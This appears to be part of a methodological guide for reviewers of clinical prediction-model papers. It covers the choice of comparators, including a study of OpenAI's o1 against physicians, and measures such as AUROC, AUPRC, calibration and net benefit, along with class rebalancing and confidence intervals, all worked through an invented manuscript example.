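*Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 models and found that the performance of conventional and machine-learning models largely overlapped, except for predictions up to six months ahead, where machine learning looked better. But only about two conventional models made such short-term predictions, compared with about 15 machine-learning models, and that is too few to attribute the difference to machine learning.

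Regression may perform as well as more flexible methods because clinical data sets are often small and flexible methods need more data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a random forest, which averages many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many outcome events per predictor as regression to perform stably. The gap may close as data sets grow. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes tree-based methods as competitive with deep learning on tables of up to a few thousand patients, with their advantage narrowing in larger ones.

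A new network should also be compared with the strongest available alternative, which may not be regression. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) tested a new model that predicts patients' outcomes from gene activity. In a corrected analysis, its average lead was 0.065 over gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the last. Its lead over TabPFN v3.5, a network already trained on other tables, was only 0.013. Its lead over DeepSurv, a network for survival data, shrank from 0.039 to 0.014 after the correction and was no longer statistically significant. A comparison with gradient boosting alone would have greatly overstated the model's lead over existing methods.

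### Images and text

Deep learning's advantage over regression is better supported for images and free text than for tables. To use regression on a chest X-ray, someone must first decide what to measure, such as the width of the heart, and the regression cannot use anything they leave out. A network can start from the pixels and learn what to measure. Hu and colleagues doubt that machine learning adds much for tables but say it is clearly superior for images and text.

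Christodoulou and colleagues suggest this is because machine learning tends to do well when the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in handwriting recognition. Many fractures are plainly visible on an X-ray, but whether a patient dies within 30 days depends on many factors that no record contains.

An image model may still need a simple comparator, particularly when it predicts a future event. A network that predicts death from chest X-rays might mostly be estimating the patients' ages. Comparing it with a regression on age, sex and known diagnoses would reveal this.

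### Unfair comparisons

Researchers can easily put a regression at a disadvantage without meaning to. Suppose both very low and very high body temperatures raise the risk of death. A regression with one straight-line term for temperature may find almost no relationship, while a neural network can learn the curve. Adding a curved term to the regression would remove much of the network's advantage, but only seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review reported looking for curved relationships. Another 20 divided continuous predictors into categories for the regression, which can put a 66-year-old patient in the same group as a 90-year-old.

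Tuning can also favour one side, as when researchers try hundreds of settings for their network but run the regression once with the software's defaults. Poor tuning can weaken machine-learning models too, and the 2019 review found that in at least half of the studies it was unclear how researchers had tuned the most common ones. The review's five signs did not cover curved terms, so even the 145 better comparisons may have been unfair to regression.

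If the models use different predictors, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. For example, a regression on age and sex might score 0.82, and a neural network that also uses 50 blood results might score 0.91. If the regression scored 0.90 when fitted to the same 52 predictors, 0.08 of the 0.09 gain would have come from the blood results. Data leakage can also make one model wrongly appear to outperform another, as it did in the civil-war studies.

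Reviewers should also check what the authors mean by "regression". Hu and colleagues distinguish regressions that experts specify in advance from those whose predictors and settings an algorithm chooses from the data. Aerts and colleagues classed some logistic regressions as machine learning because the original papers had presented them that way, and these made up 17% of the models in their machine-learning category.

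### The score already in use

A hospital that already uses a risk score wants to know whether the new model would be better. In heart failure, the common benchmark is the Seattle Heart Failure Model, published in 2006, which Aerts and colleagues call the most widely used prediction tool for these patients. Later studies found its discrimination better in some populations than in the original one and worse in others. Authors therefore have to calculate the score for their own test patients instead of copying its AUROC from the original paper.

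Even then, the new model has an advantage because it was trained on patients from the same hospital and the score usually was not. Researchers can reduce this advantage by refitting the score's weights on their training set. If the new model's lead disappears, the hospital may only need to update its score. A slightly less accurate score may also be worth keeping if a nurse can calculate it at the bedside from five measurements.

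### Doctors as the comparator

In a reader study, clinicians assess the same cases as the model, and researchers compare both with a reference standard, the best available evidence of the right answer. Four parts of the design largely determine what the result means.

The result of comparing a model with human readers depends partly on who the readers are. Results from two readers may not apply to others, and a model that beats trainees may not beat specialists. The information readers get also matters. Giving them only what the model gets is a fair test of how well each uses that information, but it can handicap doctors who would normally examine the patient or look at an earlier scan. Time matters too, because readers who have to rush, or who have an hour for a case that would normally get five minutes, may perform differently from usual.

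The reference standard should not depend on the readers or the model. A biopsy result is better than the opinion of a panel of three other radiologists, because the panel's opinion would count a reader as wrong for spotting something the panel missed. A doctor's yes-or-no answers give a single sensitivity and specificity, so researchers should compare the model's sensitivity with the doctor's at the same specificity.

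Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use*, reviewed 91 brain and spine imaging studies from 2025 and found that only 17 (18.7%) had compared the model with radiologists on the same data and task.

| Task | Studies | With a human comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Several tasks | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Prediction | 35 | 5 (14%) |
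| Classification | 26 | 1 (4%) |
| Segmentation (outlining a structure) | 8 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 1 (20%) |

Sulaimanov and colleagues consider the zero for segmentation appropriate because experts' outlines already serve as the reference standard. They are more worried about classification and prediction, which directly inform decisions. The figure for classification is hard to excuse because radiologists classify the same images every day. For prediction, an existing risk score may be the better comparator, since doctors rarely estimate a patient's future risk as a number. The review searched only PubMed, and only for papers that mentioned terms such as "bias" or "external validation", so its 91 studies may have been done more carefully than most.

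### A language model against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two physicians on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the number of cases in which the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

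| | On arrival | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Much of this design is good. The cases were real, and the blinding worked. When asked to guess the source of the lists, the graders answered "can't tell" for 83.6% and 94.4% of them. But two physicians are too few to represent physicians in general. On admission, o1 beat the first physician by two cases, but that physician beat the second by seven.

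The preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reports that both readers were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and saw the same text as the model. All the patients were later admitted, so the study cannot show how o1 would do with people who could safely go home. From the second stage on, the text included the treating doctors' assessments. The first stage is therefore the cleanest test of independent diagnosis, although even there the text included a presumptive diagnosis recorded at triage.

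The two graders had also set the reference diagnoses after reading each patient's full record. Blinding should have stopped them from favouring either side, but they gave the same grade only 54% of the time, so "very close" is partly a matter of opinion.

Listing diagnoses is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the study did not analyse which patients the model gets wrong.

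There is good evidence that o1 could produce better lists than these two physicians from the same written notes. Newer models have replaced o1 and may well do better, but the study design would have the same limits with a stronger model.

### Doctors using the model

If doctors will make the final decision, the relevant comparison is between doctors with the model and doctors without it. Researchers can have each reader assess every case with and without the model, some weeks apart so that they forget the cases, or randomly assign each reader to work with or without it. Sulaimanov and colleagues cite a trial by Kang and colleagues in which readers performed better with AI assistance.

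A model's performance on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help. Brodeur and colleagues compared a preview version of o1 with results from earlier studies of GPT-4, an older model. The table gives the earlier median scores on two small sets of written cases.

| | Five cases on managing patients | Six cases on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
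| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% | 74% |

Xing suggests, based on the first column, that doctors may have deferred to the model. The second column is evidence against this, since physicians with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone and hardly better than physicians without it. They may have ignored good advice or not known how to ask for it. There are too few cases to be confident in either explanation.

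A chatbot meant for the public should be tested with patients. In *AI in primary care*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) describe a study that gave members of the public written medical cases and randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot. They conclude that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors, although the three models in the study are now old. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that current tests of language models do not reflect the complexity of dealing with human users. Finding out whether patients also end up healthier requires a randomised trial.

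### Beating the best published score

Computer science has an "iron rule" that a new method should beat the best earlier score on a shared data set. The rule works well for judging methods because a new method cannot score higher just by being tested on easier cases, and its developers cannot choose a weak comparator if the leading score is public.

Since the 1950s, researchers have used difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a benchmark for diagnostic programs. On 70 of these cases, the preview version of o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. This is good evidence of progress between the two models. But clinicians had selected and tidied up the cases for teaching, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that models may do worse on messy hospital records.

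Readers also cannot tell from a leading score whether a better one is possible. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) estimated the best performance that any model could reach with the variables in a data set. For a public data set of 99,343 hospital stays that researchers use to predict readmission, the estimated ceiling for balanced accuracy was 0.6225, and well-tuned gradient boosting reached 0.6223. Its AUROC was 0.669, almost the same as the 0.667 in an earlier paper.

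Adding clinical variables to the administrative ones helped more, raising the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.667. The ceiling is an estimate from a fitted model and was still rising slightly as the training data grew, so a better method might add a little. But a team could gain 0.002 on this benchmark and claim the best published score without making a hospital any better at predicting who will be readmitted.

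### The comparison missing from the invented manuscript

The invented manuscript has no comparator. The reviewer should ask for two, both tested on the same 800 patients after the authors have split the data again by patient. The first is a logistic regression with about ten predictors chosen in advance by doctors, including age and vital signs, and nonlinear terms where appropriate. The training set has about 160 deaths, or roughly 16 per predictor, which is modest for a regression and very few for a neural network. The second is a regression on all of the network's predictors, with a penalty to limit overfitting, so that readers can separate the effect of the method from that of the extra predictors.

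The other comparator is the score the hospital already uses to identify patients at risk of dying. If it has none, the authors should choose a published score they can calculate from the records. They should report each difference in AUROC with a confidence interval, because with 40 deaths a small difference could easily be due to chance.

A comparison with doctors would need new data, since admission notes rarely contain a numerical estimate of the risk of death. The hospital could ask admitting doctors to write one down before they see the network's prediction. The reviewer need not insist on this for a first paper, as long as the authors do not claim their network predicts death better than doctors.

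## Which measures of performance to ask for

An AUROC of 0.91 shows how well the network ranks patients, but not whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate or whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The final version is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

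Van Calster and colleagues judged performance measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct risks. It should also have a clear purpose, either describing the predictions statistically or evaluating decisions while properly weighing the harms of different mistakes. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither. The researchers recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

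### Counting correct classifications

Suppose the hospital would closely monitor any patient whose risk of death is at least 10%. At this threshold, the network in the invented manuscript flags 32 of the 40 test admissions that ended in death and 96 of the 960 that did not, for a total of 128 out of 1,000. It misses eight deaths and correctly leaves 864 survivors unflagged.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Advice of Van Calster and colleagues |
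|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (32 + 864) / 1,000 | 89.6% | Avoid |
| Sensitivity | 32 / 40 | 80% | Optional, with specificity |
| Specificity | 864 / 960 | 90% | Optional, with sensitivity |
| Positive predictive value | 32 / 128 | 25% | Optional, with negative predictive value |
| Negative predictive value | 864 / 872 | 99.1% | Optional, with positive predictive value |
| F1 | 2 × 32 / (2 × 32 + 96 + 8) | 0.38 | Avoid |

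A model with an accuracy of 89.6% is less accurate than a rule that predicts survival for everyone, which would be right 96% of the time without identifying a single patient at risk. Accuracy also gives a missed death the same weight as a false alarm, which few doctors would accept.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the network is right among patients with a given outcome, which the doctor does not yet know. The predictive values are more practical because they give the probability of an outcome given the network's classification. The negative predictive value of 99.1% is less impressive than it looks because 96% of all the patients survive. Authors should report these measures in pairs, since a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every patient.

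F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. It leaves out the 864 true negatives, so it depends on which outcome the authors count as positive. If they describe the network as predicting survival instead of death, its F1 rises from 0.38 to 0.94, although its predictions do not change.

Some guidelines still favour F1 for rare outcomes. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, calls F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and actual classes) particularly important for imbalanced data. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both. Their argument is stronger for models that support decisions, because neither measure accounts for how harmful each kind of mistake is. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives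 are hard to define.

### The dispute over the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is roughly an average positive predictive value. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common the outcome is. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model's AUROC is 0.934 whether 50% or 5% of people have the outcome, but its AUPRC falls from 0.918 to 0.463. Serghiou and Rough call the AUPRC "particularly useful" when one outcome is much rarer than the other. They point out that it ranges from the prevalence, for a model with no predictive ability, to 1. In the invented manuscript, such a model would score about 0.04. The usual argument for AUPRC is that a high AUROC can hide many false alarms.

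McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when the outcome is rare. They proved that

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen person with the outcome, FPR(*t*) is the share of people without the outcome who score above *t*, and π is the prevalence. The important difference is that AUPRC divides by the share of all people who score above *t*. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for much more.

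If the network ranks a survivor first and a patient who died second, swapping them would raise the AUROC by 1/38,400, or about 0.00003, and the AUPRC by about 0.0125. If the lowest-ranked of the 40 patients who died is in 500th place, just behind a survivor, swapping those two would raise the AUROC by the same amount but the AUPRC by only 0.000004, even though doctors are more likely to miss the patient in 500th place.

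The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the outcome is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are a serious problem, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

Choosing models by AUPRC can also favour groups where the outcome is more common, because their members tend to have the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Improving the overall AUROC helped both groups about equally, but improving the AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic simulation the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Results on four real data sets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, and the mathematical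 proof assumes perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group. This is therefore a risk to check for, but it won't occur in every study.

The team also found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues also reject the charge that AUROC is misleading. They argue that it measures only ranking, so no AUROC, however high, can show that a model is useful. A harsher paper, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), argues that true and false positive rates are irrelevant to the choice of treatment.

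Doctors need to know about false alarms, as supporters of AUPRC say. But the positive predictive value at the hospital's own threshold gives them this information directly, while AUPRC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Authors can report AUPRC as an extra, and McDermott and colleagues do not object to that. A reviewer should not accept it in place of AUROC, or let authors compare AUPRCs from hospitals with different death rates.

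### Whether the predicted risks are right

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate poor calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model's AUROC was 0.91, the same as in the invented manuscript. But 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted.

The simplest check is this ratio of observed to expected outcomes. If the network's predicted risks for the 1,000 test admissions add up to 80 deaths and 40 patients die, the ratio is 0.5 and the predictions are on average twice as high as they should be. A ratio of 1 is reassuring but can hide errors that cancel out, so statisticians also fit the equation

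$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and *p* the actual one. The calibration slope is *b*, and ideally equals 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is a common sign of overfitting. For example, a network that predicts 1% for patients whose risk is 2%, and 40% for patients whose risk is 25%, has a slope of about 0.67. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high overall.

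A calibration plot shows calibration in the most detail. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. If 15 of 100 patients with predicted risks of about 30% die, the curve runs below the diagonal at that point. Authors can plot groups of patients or, preferably, a smooth curve. With only 40 deaths, the curve will be uncertain and needs a confidence band.

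A reviewer should ask for the calibration curve, because single-number summaries such as the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, do not show where the errors are or in which direction they run. Van Calster and colleagues also call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated. A small study can pass it because it has too few patients to detect a problem, while a very large one can fail it because of a trivial error. Serghiou and Rough list a modified version of the test as one way to assess calibration, alongside the calibration curve and the Brier score.

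The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but a low score is easy to get when the outcome is rare. Giving every patient in the invented manuscript a risk of 4% would score 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, whereas giving everyone 50% in a balanced data set would score 0.25. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with a rule that gives everyone the average risk. If the network scored 0.030, its scaled score would be 1 − 0.030/0.0384, or about 0.22. The Brier score is proper and works well for comparing models on the same patients, but it reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a reviewer can't tell from a poor score which of them is poor.

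Studies report discrimination more often than calibration, according to Van Calster and colleagues. In the antibiotic-resistance appraisal by Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues, no deep-learning study reported calibration.

Computer science's habit of comparing methods by a single score probably explains part of this gap. A leaderboard needs one number to order its entries, and a ranking measure such as AUROC can provide it without anyone specifying a hospital or a decision. McDermott and colleagues defend AUROC for this kind of comparison. But a doctor treating a patient needs to know that patient's risk. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, also criticises accuracy and F1, which computer science papers often report, because they provide no information on calibration.

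Van Calster and colleagues are more lenient about internal validation. The test patients come from the same population as the training patients, so the average prediction should be about right, and the calibration slope may be enough. Calibration matters more when a model moves to a new hospital.

### Weighing benefit against harm

Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

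*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients, and *t* is the risk threshold. A hospital that monitors everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts monitoring up to nine patients unnecessarily for each patient who would otherwise have died unmonitored. Each false positive therefore counts as one-ninth of a true positive.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
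|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the network | 32 | 96 | 0.032 − 0.096/9 = 0.021 |
| Monitor everyone | 40 | 960 | 0.040 − 0.960/9 = −0.067 |
| Monitor no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's net benefit is equivalent to finding 21 patients who will die per 1,000 admissions, with no false alarms. The highest net benefit any model could achieve here is 0.040, or 40 per 1,000. At this threshold the network does better than both simple policies, but the authors would still have to compare it with the risk score the hospital already uses.

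Another hospital might choose a different threshold. If monitoring were cheap enough that doctors would offer it at a risk of 2%, monitoring everyone would have a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.960/49 = 0.020, and the network would have to beat that. Authors should therefore draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The range should come from medical judgement. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested 5% to 40%. Some authors instead choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but this assumes that the two are equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

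ADNEX also illustrates why Van Calster and colleagues distrust accuracy. When they corrected the model's predictions, which had been too low, its Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118. At a threshold of 10%, however, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. With higher predicted risks, the model flagged about 13 more women with malignant tumours and about 105 more with benign ones, a net increase of about 92 errors. But at a 10% threshold, one true positive is worth nine false positives, so the change was a slight improvement, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

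Net benefit is still a calculation, not an observation of what happened to patients. It assumes that monitoring helps those who need it as much as the threshold implies.

### Rebalancing a rare outcome

Researchers often worry that a network trained on data with 4% deaths will predict survival for everyone. Many therefore rebalance the training data so that half of the cases are deaths. They can copy records of deaths at random (oversampling), discard records of survivors at random (undersampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial records of deaths by blending similar real ones.

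The worry is mostly about the threshold. A network that never predicts a risk above 50% classifies everyone as a survivor if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 10%. Rebalancing the data from 4% deaths to 50% also distorts the predicted risks. Like a case-control sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, it multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 24. A true risk of 4% becomes a prediction of 50%, and a true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes a prediction of about 73% (odds of 24 to 9).

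If the hospital kept its 10% threshold, the rebalanced network would flag everyone whose true risk was above about 0.5%. Suppose it flagged 39 of the 40 patients who died and 560 of the survivors. The net benefit would be 0.039 − 0.560/9 = −0.023, which is worse than having no network, even though the AUROC could still be 0.91.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rebalancing improves the ranking, using ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The table gives the results of one of the paper's models, which predicts undiagnosed diabetes. The outcome has a prevalence of 4.0%, the same as in the invented manuscript.

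| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| Undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the odds by 24 should shift the intercept by −ln 24, or −3.18, and random oversampling and undersampling both produced shifts close to this. In one exception to the overall pattern, undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, but it also worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only a 1:1 balance, and milder rebalancing might do less damage.

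*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found that rebalancing the classes made logistic regression strongly overestimate risk. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes a study of 1,566 models in four health databases in which random resampling generally did not raise the AUROC and made the models overestimate risk. The simplest alternative is to train on the original data and choose a suitable threshold.

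Researchers who have already rebalanced their data by random resampling can correct the predictions by dividing the predicted odds by 24, which turns 73% back into 10%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* also proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. Dividing the odds this way does not work for SMOTE, according to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), because the artificial patients change more than the death rate. In the diabetes example, dividing by 24 would make the SMOTE model's predictions too low.

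A more general method is to estimate *a* and *b* in the calibration equation from a sample with the natural death rate, then use the equation to convert each prediction. Researchers should estimate them on a tuning set, because fitting the correction to the test set would be a form of leakage. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, one such step removed the damage in five public data sets and lowered the AUROC by only 0.002. But *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that recalibration did not always repair the predictions. Authors therefore need to show a calibration plot made after the correction.

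In PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues ask whether researchers who corrected for class imbalance during development then recalibrated the model, and whether they evaluated it on data without the correction. A rebalanced test set would hide the distortion, because half of its patients die and a network that predicts a 50% risk of death for an average patient therefore looks well calibrated.

The invented manuscript does not mention rebalancing, so the reviewer has to ask about it. A model trained on the original data can also be poorly calibrated. One of the regressions that Andersen and colleagues fitted without resampling, for cardiovascular death, had a calibration intercept of −3.30. So whatever they answer, the authors should provide a calibration plot for test patients with the natural 4% death rate, along with the decision curve and the distribution of predicted risks.

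## Sample size and uncertainty

The invented manuscript's AUROC, calibration plot and decision curve all depend on the same 40 deaths. A different sample of 1,000 test admissions would have given different figures, and so would a different training set. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much the results could have varied by chance, and whether the reported uncertainty accounts for variation in the test set, the training set or both.

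| Source of uncertainty | How to see it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients fell into the test set | Test the same network on other patients | More test patients with the outcome |
| Which patients fell into the training set | Retrain on other patients and compare | More training patients |
| Random variation between training runs | Retrain on the same patients with a new random seed | Averaging several networks |
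| One patient's predicted risk | Compare the risks that equally good models give that patient | More training patients, but only partly |

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines the network's starting weights and the order in which the network processes the training patients' data. Variation from the training set and the seed also adds to the uncertainty about one patient's risk. Predicted risks for individual patients can change a lot even when the AUROC stays the same.

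### Which patients fell into the test set

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. If researchers drew many test sets from the same population and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain a model's true performance. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US FDA requires companies to report such intervals when they submit AI medical devices for approval.

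For an AUROC of *A*, measured on $n_1$ people with the outcome and $n_0$ without it, a common approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error as

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{V_0\,(n_0-1)+V_1\,(n_1-1)+A-A^2}{n_0\,n_1}}$$

where $V_1=\frac{A(1-A)^2}{2-A}$ and $V_0=\frac{A^2(1-A)}{1+A}$. With *A* = 0.91, 40 deaths and 960 survivors, the standard error is 0.031. The interval is 0.91 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 0.85 to 0.97.

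Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths. If the test set had 96,000 survivors instead of 960, the interval would still be 0.85 to 0.97. Reviewers should therefore check the number of outcome events before judging a study by its number of patients.

The network detected 32 of the 40 deaths. For a proportion $\hat p$ among *n* people, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

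with *z* = 1.96. A sensitivity of 80% therefore has an interval of about 65% to 90%. The network might miss one death in ten or one in three, and a hospital would probably feel differently about those two networks.

Both formulas assume the test cases are independent, and repeat admissions break this assumption. Suppose ten test patients died within 30 days of both their admissions. They account for 20 of the 40 deaths recorded in the test set, so only 30 people died. If the network predicts the same risk for each of these patients' two admissions, the second adds no information, and the margin around the AUROC grows from about 0.06 to 0.075.

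The bootstrap can allow for this. Once the authors have split the data by patient, the test set has 800 patients. They draw 800 patients at random, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. They include all of each drawn patient's admissions, calculate the AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Drawing admissions instead of patients would repeat the mistake in the formulas.

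Researchers can also use the bootstrap to compare two models. They calculate both AUROCs in each bootstrap sample and subtract one from the other, which accounts for both models being tested on the same patients.

André and colleagues tested several versions of the bootstrap with 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks. Intervals from the "basic" bootstrap were usually the worst at containing the true value as often as they should, so papers should name the method they used. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending mainly on the measure and the task.

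No interval, however calculated, corrects for bias such as the inflation from leakage.

### Error bars over random seeds

Computer scientists often train the same network several times with different seeds and report the mean score with its standard deviation. Suppose five runs for the invented manuscript give AUROCs of 0.908, 0.909, 0.910, 0.911 and 0.912. The result could be reported as 0.910 ± 0.002, which looks extremely precise. But all five networks were tested on the same 40 deaths, so the 0.002 doesn't measure how much the score might differ in other patients. That margin is about 0.06, some 30 times larger.

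Training another 50 networks would not help, because it adds no patients. Retraining on different patients would reveal the second kind of uncertainty. Authors can do this by bootstrapping the training set and repeating the entire fitting procedure, including tuning, on each resample.

The kind of uncertainty that matters depends on the claim. A hospital that plans to use one trained network needs the interval over test patients. When a paper claims that a new training method is better than an old one, readers also need to see how results vary across seeds and training sets, because the apparent improvement could come from a lucky seed or training set. André and colleagues treat the performance of a trained model and the variability of a learning procedure as separate problems. Error bars over seeds are a reasonable way to show part of the procedure's variability, but they mislead readers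 who take them for the uncertainty in a trained model's performance.

### How often papers give an interval

For *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) read all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in images) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 54.8% reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

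They then reconstructed intervals for 77 of the papers, estimating the missing standard deviations from the average scores. These scores were Dice coefficients, which measure how well two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, but the typical gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In about 65% of the papers, the second-best method's score fell within the best method's interval.

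That overlap does not prove that the two methods are equally good. Both are tested on the same images and tend to do worse on the same ones, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, a follow-up that added 126 classification papers from the same conference. They estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner.

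| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that tested whether the difference was significant | 13% | 10% |
| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Papers with enough information to estimate the probability | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods. In 86% of the classification papers, this claim had more than a 5% chance of being false, which does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. By construction, the chance cannot exceed 50% for any paper.

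For example, suppose a new method gets 25 of 500 test images right that the old one gets wrong, and the old method gets 20 right that the new one gets wrong. The new method's accuracy is then 0.01 higher, the typical lead in these papers. By the team's formula, there is about a 23% chance that the old method is actually as good or better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, that chance would fall to about 2%.

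The estimates are weakened by the papers' failure to report how often the two methods were right on the same images, so the team used typical values from other data. Using higher or lower values did not change the overall conclusion. MICCAI is one conference and cannot represent all of health research, but the result is more worrying because MICCAI is selective.

Many of the papers that reported variability measured the wrong kind. Only five segmentation papers and no classification papers gave a standard deviation from an independent test set. The other papers that reported variability calculated it across cross-validation folds or training configurations, or did not explain their method clearly.

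### How many patients a test needs

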